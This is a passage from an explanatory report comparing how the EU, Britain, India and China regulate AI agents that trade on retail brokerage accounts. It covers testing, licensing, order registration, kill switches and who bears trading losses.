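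The testing requirement would be the hardest to meet. Scalable would have to test an algorithm that consists of another company's model and an instruction the customer has just typed. ESMA recommends that firms consider retesting when they retrain a machine-learning component or replace an outside provider, so a new version of Claude or a switch to ChatGPT could mean more tests.

Because a bank can't test every instruction in advance, the most workable way to apply the standard to connected agents seems to be testing whether the bank's own system blocks oversized, repeated or mispriced orders from any model. Scalable needs some checks of this kind anyway, because ESMA expects even firms that don't trade algorithmically to guard against erroneous orders.

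### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds little to the regulation of automated trading because its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. ESMA says that AI-based algorithmic trading is not currently on the list of high-risk uses, which is reviewed every year. The list does include systems that assess whether a person is creditworthy, so the Act sets stricter rules for AI that makes lending decisions than for AI that trades customers' money.

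Trading systems that interact directly with people can still fall under the Act's transparency rules, which require the provider to make clear to users that they are dealing with an AI. This does little for a customer who deliberately connected Claude to a brokerage account, since they already know it is an AI.

### Britain: licences and duties to customers

Britain kept its own version of the MiFID II rules on algorithmic trading after leaving the EU. But for agents that act for consumers, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has focused on which companies need a licence and how they treat customers. In 2025 it said it did not plan extra rules for AI.

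The FCA held to that position after a July 2026 review led by Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors. Finance Magnates' *FCA's Landmark AI Review Lands After the Agents Already Arrived* reports that the review proposed no AI-specific regulation and relied on two existing regimes. The Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and the Senior Managers Regime makes named executives accountable for their part of the business.

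*The Mills Review*, from the FCA, is fairly optimistic about agents. It notes that only 9% of consumers use traditional financial advice and suggests that AI could help fill the gap. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the review describes a future in which consumers mainly approve what their agents recommend or do. According to the review, this is workable if the systems are reliable and auditable and can pass complex or sensitive cases to people.

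On 24 November 2026 the FCA published a web page, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), with more specific expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, reports that the FCA's main concern is agents that go beyond giving information to move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions. Some of these products may need authorisation from the start, and others may need it later as they develop.

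The FCA also warned that a technology company can't avoid authorisation by calling itself a provider (Stan, 2026, *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*). Firms that use agents keep their obligations, as do their senior managers, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026).

Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, a company that carries on a regulated activity without authorisation generally can't enforce the resulting agreement, and the customer can claim back money paid under it, plus compensation for any resulting loss. Managing someone else's investments at one's own discretion is a regulated activity. An unauthorised AI company whose agent did this could face such claims, though it might argue that the customer was managing the investments.

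### India: rules for ordinary investors

India has gone furthest in writing rules for automated orders from ordinary investors. Its markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), set out the framework in February 2025, then postponed it because brokers needed more time. According to SEBI (2025), the framework has applied to all brokers since 1 April 2026.

The framework covers orders sent through a broker's API, the interface that connects outside software to the broker's systems. The National Stock Exchange's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2025) confirms that every order a client sends this way counts as an algorithmic order and must carry a tag. Automated market orders are banned, so an agent has to set a price limit.

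Investors who write their own program need to register it with the exchange only if it sends more than ten orders a second. Brokers must reject orders above that rate from an unregistered program, according to Finsec Law's *NSE Releases Implementation Standards for Retail Participation in Algorithmic Trading*. The investor also needs a static (fixed) IP address, which lets the broker trace the orders.

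Companies that supply algorithms to others face stricter conditions. SEBI's *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading* (2025) requires the exchange to accept them first, and the broker must get the exchange's permission for each algorithm. The supplier acts as the broker's agent, and the broker alone handles customers' complaints. The exchange must be able to stop orders from a particular algorithm with a kill switch.

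SEBI calls an algorithm a "black box" if the user doesn't know its logic and can't replicate it. The supplier must register as a research analyst, keep a research report on the algorithm, and register the algorithm again whenever its logic changes. A language model that picks stocks seems to fit this description, and AI companies update their models often. NSE also requires suppliers' strategies to run on the broker's servers, which is hard to reconcile with a model that runs on an AI company's computers.

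Two Indian brokers let AI assistants connect, but with much less authority than Robinhood allows. Upstox's connection cannot execute trades. Zerodha describes its connection as read-only except for GTT ("good till triggered") orders, which wait until a stock reaches a chosen price. Commercial caution could explain these limits just as well as the rules do.

IANS's *SEBI plans graded broker compliance, AI sandbox and corporate bond market reforms* (2026) reported in October that SEBI was also finalising AI guidelines that include kill switches and human oversight. The guidelines were still unpublished in mid-November, according to IANS's *SEBI to issue AI usage guidelines for capital markets* (2026).

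### China: report before trading

China's securities regulator issued trial rules on program trading in stocks in May 2024, and they took effect that October. They cover trading in which a computer program automatically generates or sends orders. Read literally, the definition includes an AI agent that trades once a week.

Investors must report before they start program trading. A broker's customer gives the broker details of the account, the source of its money, any borrowing, the type of strategy, the maximum order rate and the software, and the broker must check them before trading begins. An account that sends or cancels at least 300 orders in a second, or 20,000 in a day, counts as high-frequency and faces extra requirements.

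An agent that chooses its strategy each day would be hard to describe on such a form. Writing that a language model makes the decisions would be accurate, but the broker would learn little about what the agent is going to buy.

### Registration, stopping and losses

| | Who must register or report | Who must be able to stop the orders | Who bears a trading loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | The investment firm, if it trades algorithmically | The same firm | The customer, unless the firm broke its duties |
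| Britain | Any company whose agent carries on a regulated activity | The investment firm, if it trades algorithmically | The customer, unless a firm broke its duties or lacked a licence it needed |
| India | Suppliers and their algorithms; investors whose own program exceeds ten orders a second | The exchange, for each registered algorithm | The investor, for a self-made program; the broker handles complaints about a supplier's |
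| China | The investor, through the broker | The reporting duty does not settle this | The reporting duty does not settle this |

Requiring registration based on order speed would miss most of the agents that brokers now offer. An Indian investor who sent ten orders a second throughout the 6.25-hour trading day could place 225,000 orders without registering. In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, roughly 373 agents caused a crash after a false headline while together sending only 1.6 orders a second, well below the Indian limit for one person.

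India's tags partly address this problem by letting an exchange see that many automated orders are arriving at once. But slow programs use a standardised tag instead of being registered individually, so the exchange may be unable to tell which model they use or to stop one faulty agent without affecting others.

Requiring a firm or an exchange to hold the kill switch makes sense because the customer may be asleep and the agent's own software may not have one. Wang and Saxena found that none of the 15 academic designs they reviewed described a way to halt trading without waiting for the model, so an agent built from those designs would depend on the broker to stop it.

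Despite their different rules, all four systems generally leave ordinary trading losses with the customer, as the United States does. The rules mainly determine whether the customer has someone to complain to when the agent or the broker malfunctions.

### Do such rules shut small investors out?

In November 2026, Business Standard's *Street signs* (2026) reported that India's National Stock Exchange (NSE) had warned brokers against passing off ordinary investors as "tech-savvy" to give them static IP access. The exchange reserves that access for investors who program their own algorithms. These investors must also sign an undertaking that they won't use the exchange's grievance process for losses caused by the algorithm's logic. A broker that fails to obtain this undertaking can be fined ₹5,000 per client, up to ₹100,000.

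Investors may therefore automate their trading this way only if they can program, whether their strategy is reckless or as cautious as buying a little of an index fund each month. The distinction between customers who can program and those who can't is also becoming harder to apply, because a customer can ask Claude to write the program.

Compliance costs can exclude people too. Suppose testing and supervising agents costs a broker $200,000 a year, however many customers use them. That is $1.33 per customer for a broker with 150,000 customers, but $200 for one with 1,000, or about 12% of the $1,700 in an average Robinhood agentic account. A small broker might decide not to offer agents, while large institutions would keep using their own software. Seipp made the opposite case for Scalable's service, telling Hong it "creates a level-playing field".

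Direct rules can also widen access to automated trading. SEBI wrote its framework partly because small investors were asking for automated trading, which institutions already had. In *A comprehensive overview of NSE’s circular* (2025), Zerodha welcomed the exchange's version as a clean and secure framework that lets individuals automate up to ten orders a second without registering. As a broker, Zerodha benefits from that trading, but the framework did give self-taught programmers clear permission to automate.

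India's rules are hardest to defend where access depends on the customer's programming skill, which is a poor guide to how much the agent could lose. A limit on borrowing or account size would address that risk more directly and still allow a small, cautious agent. Europe's pre-trade checks are closer to this approach because they apply to the order regardless of who wrote the program.
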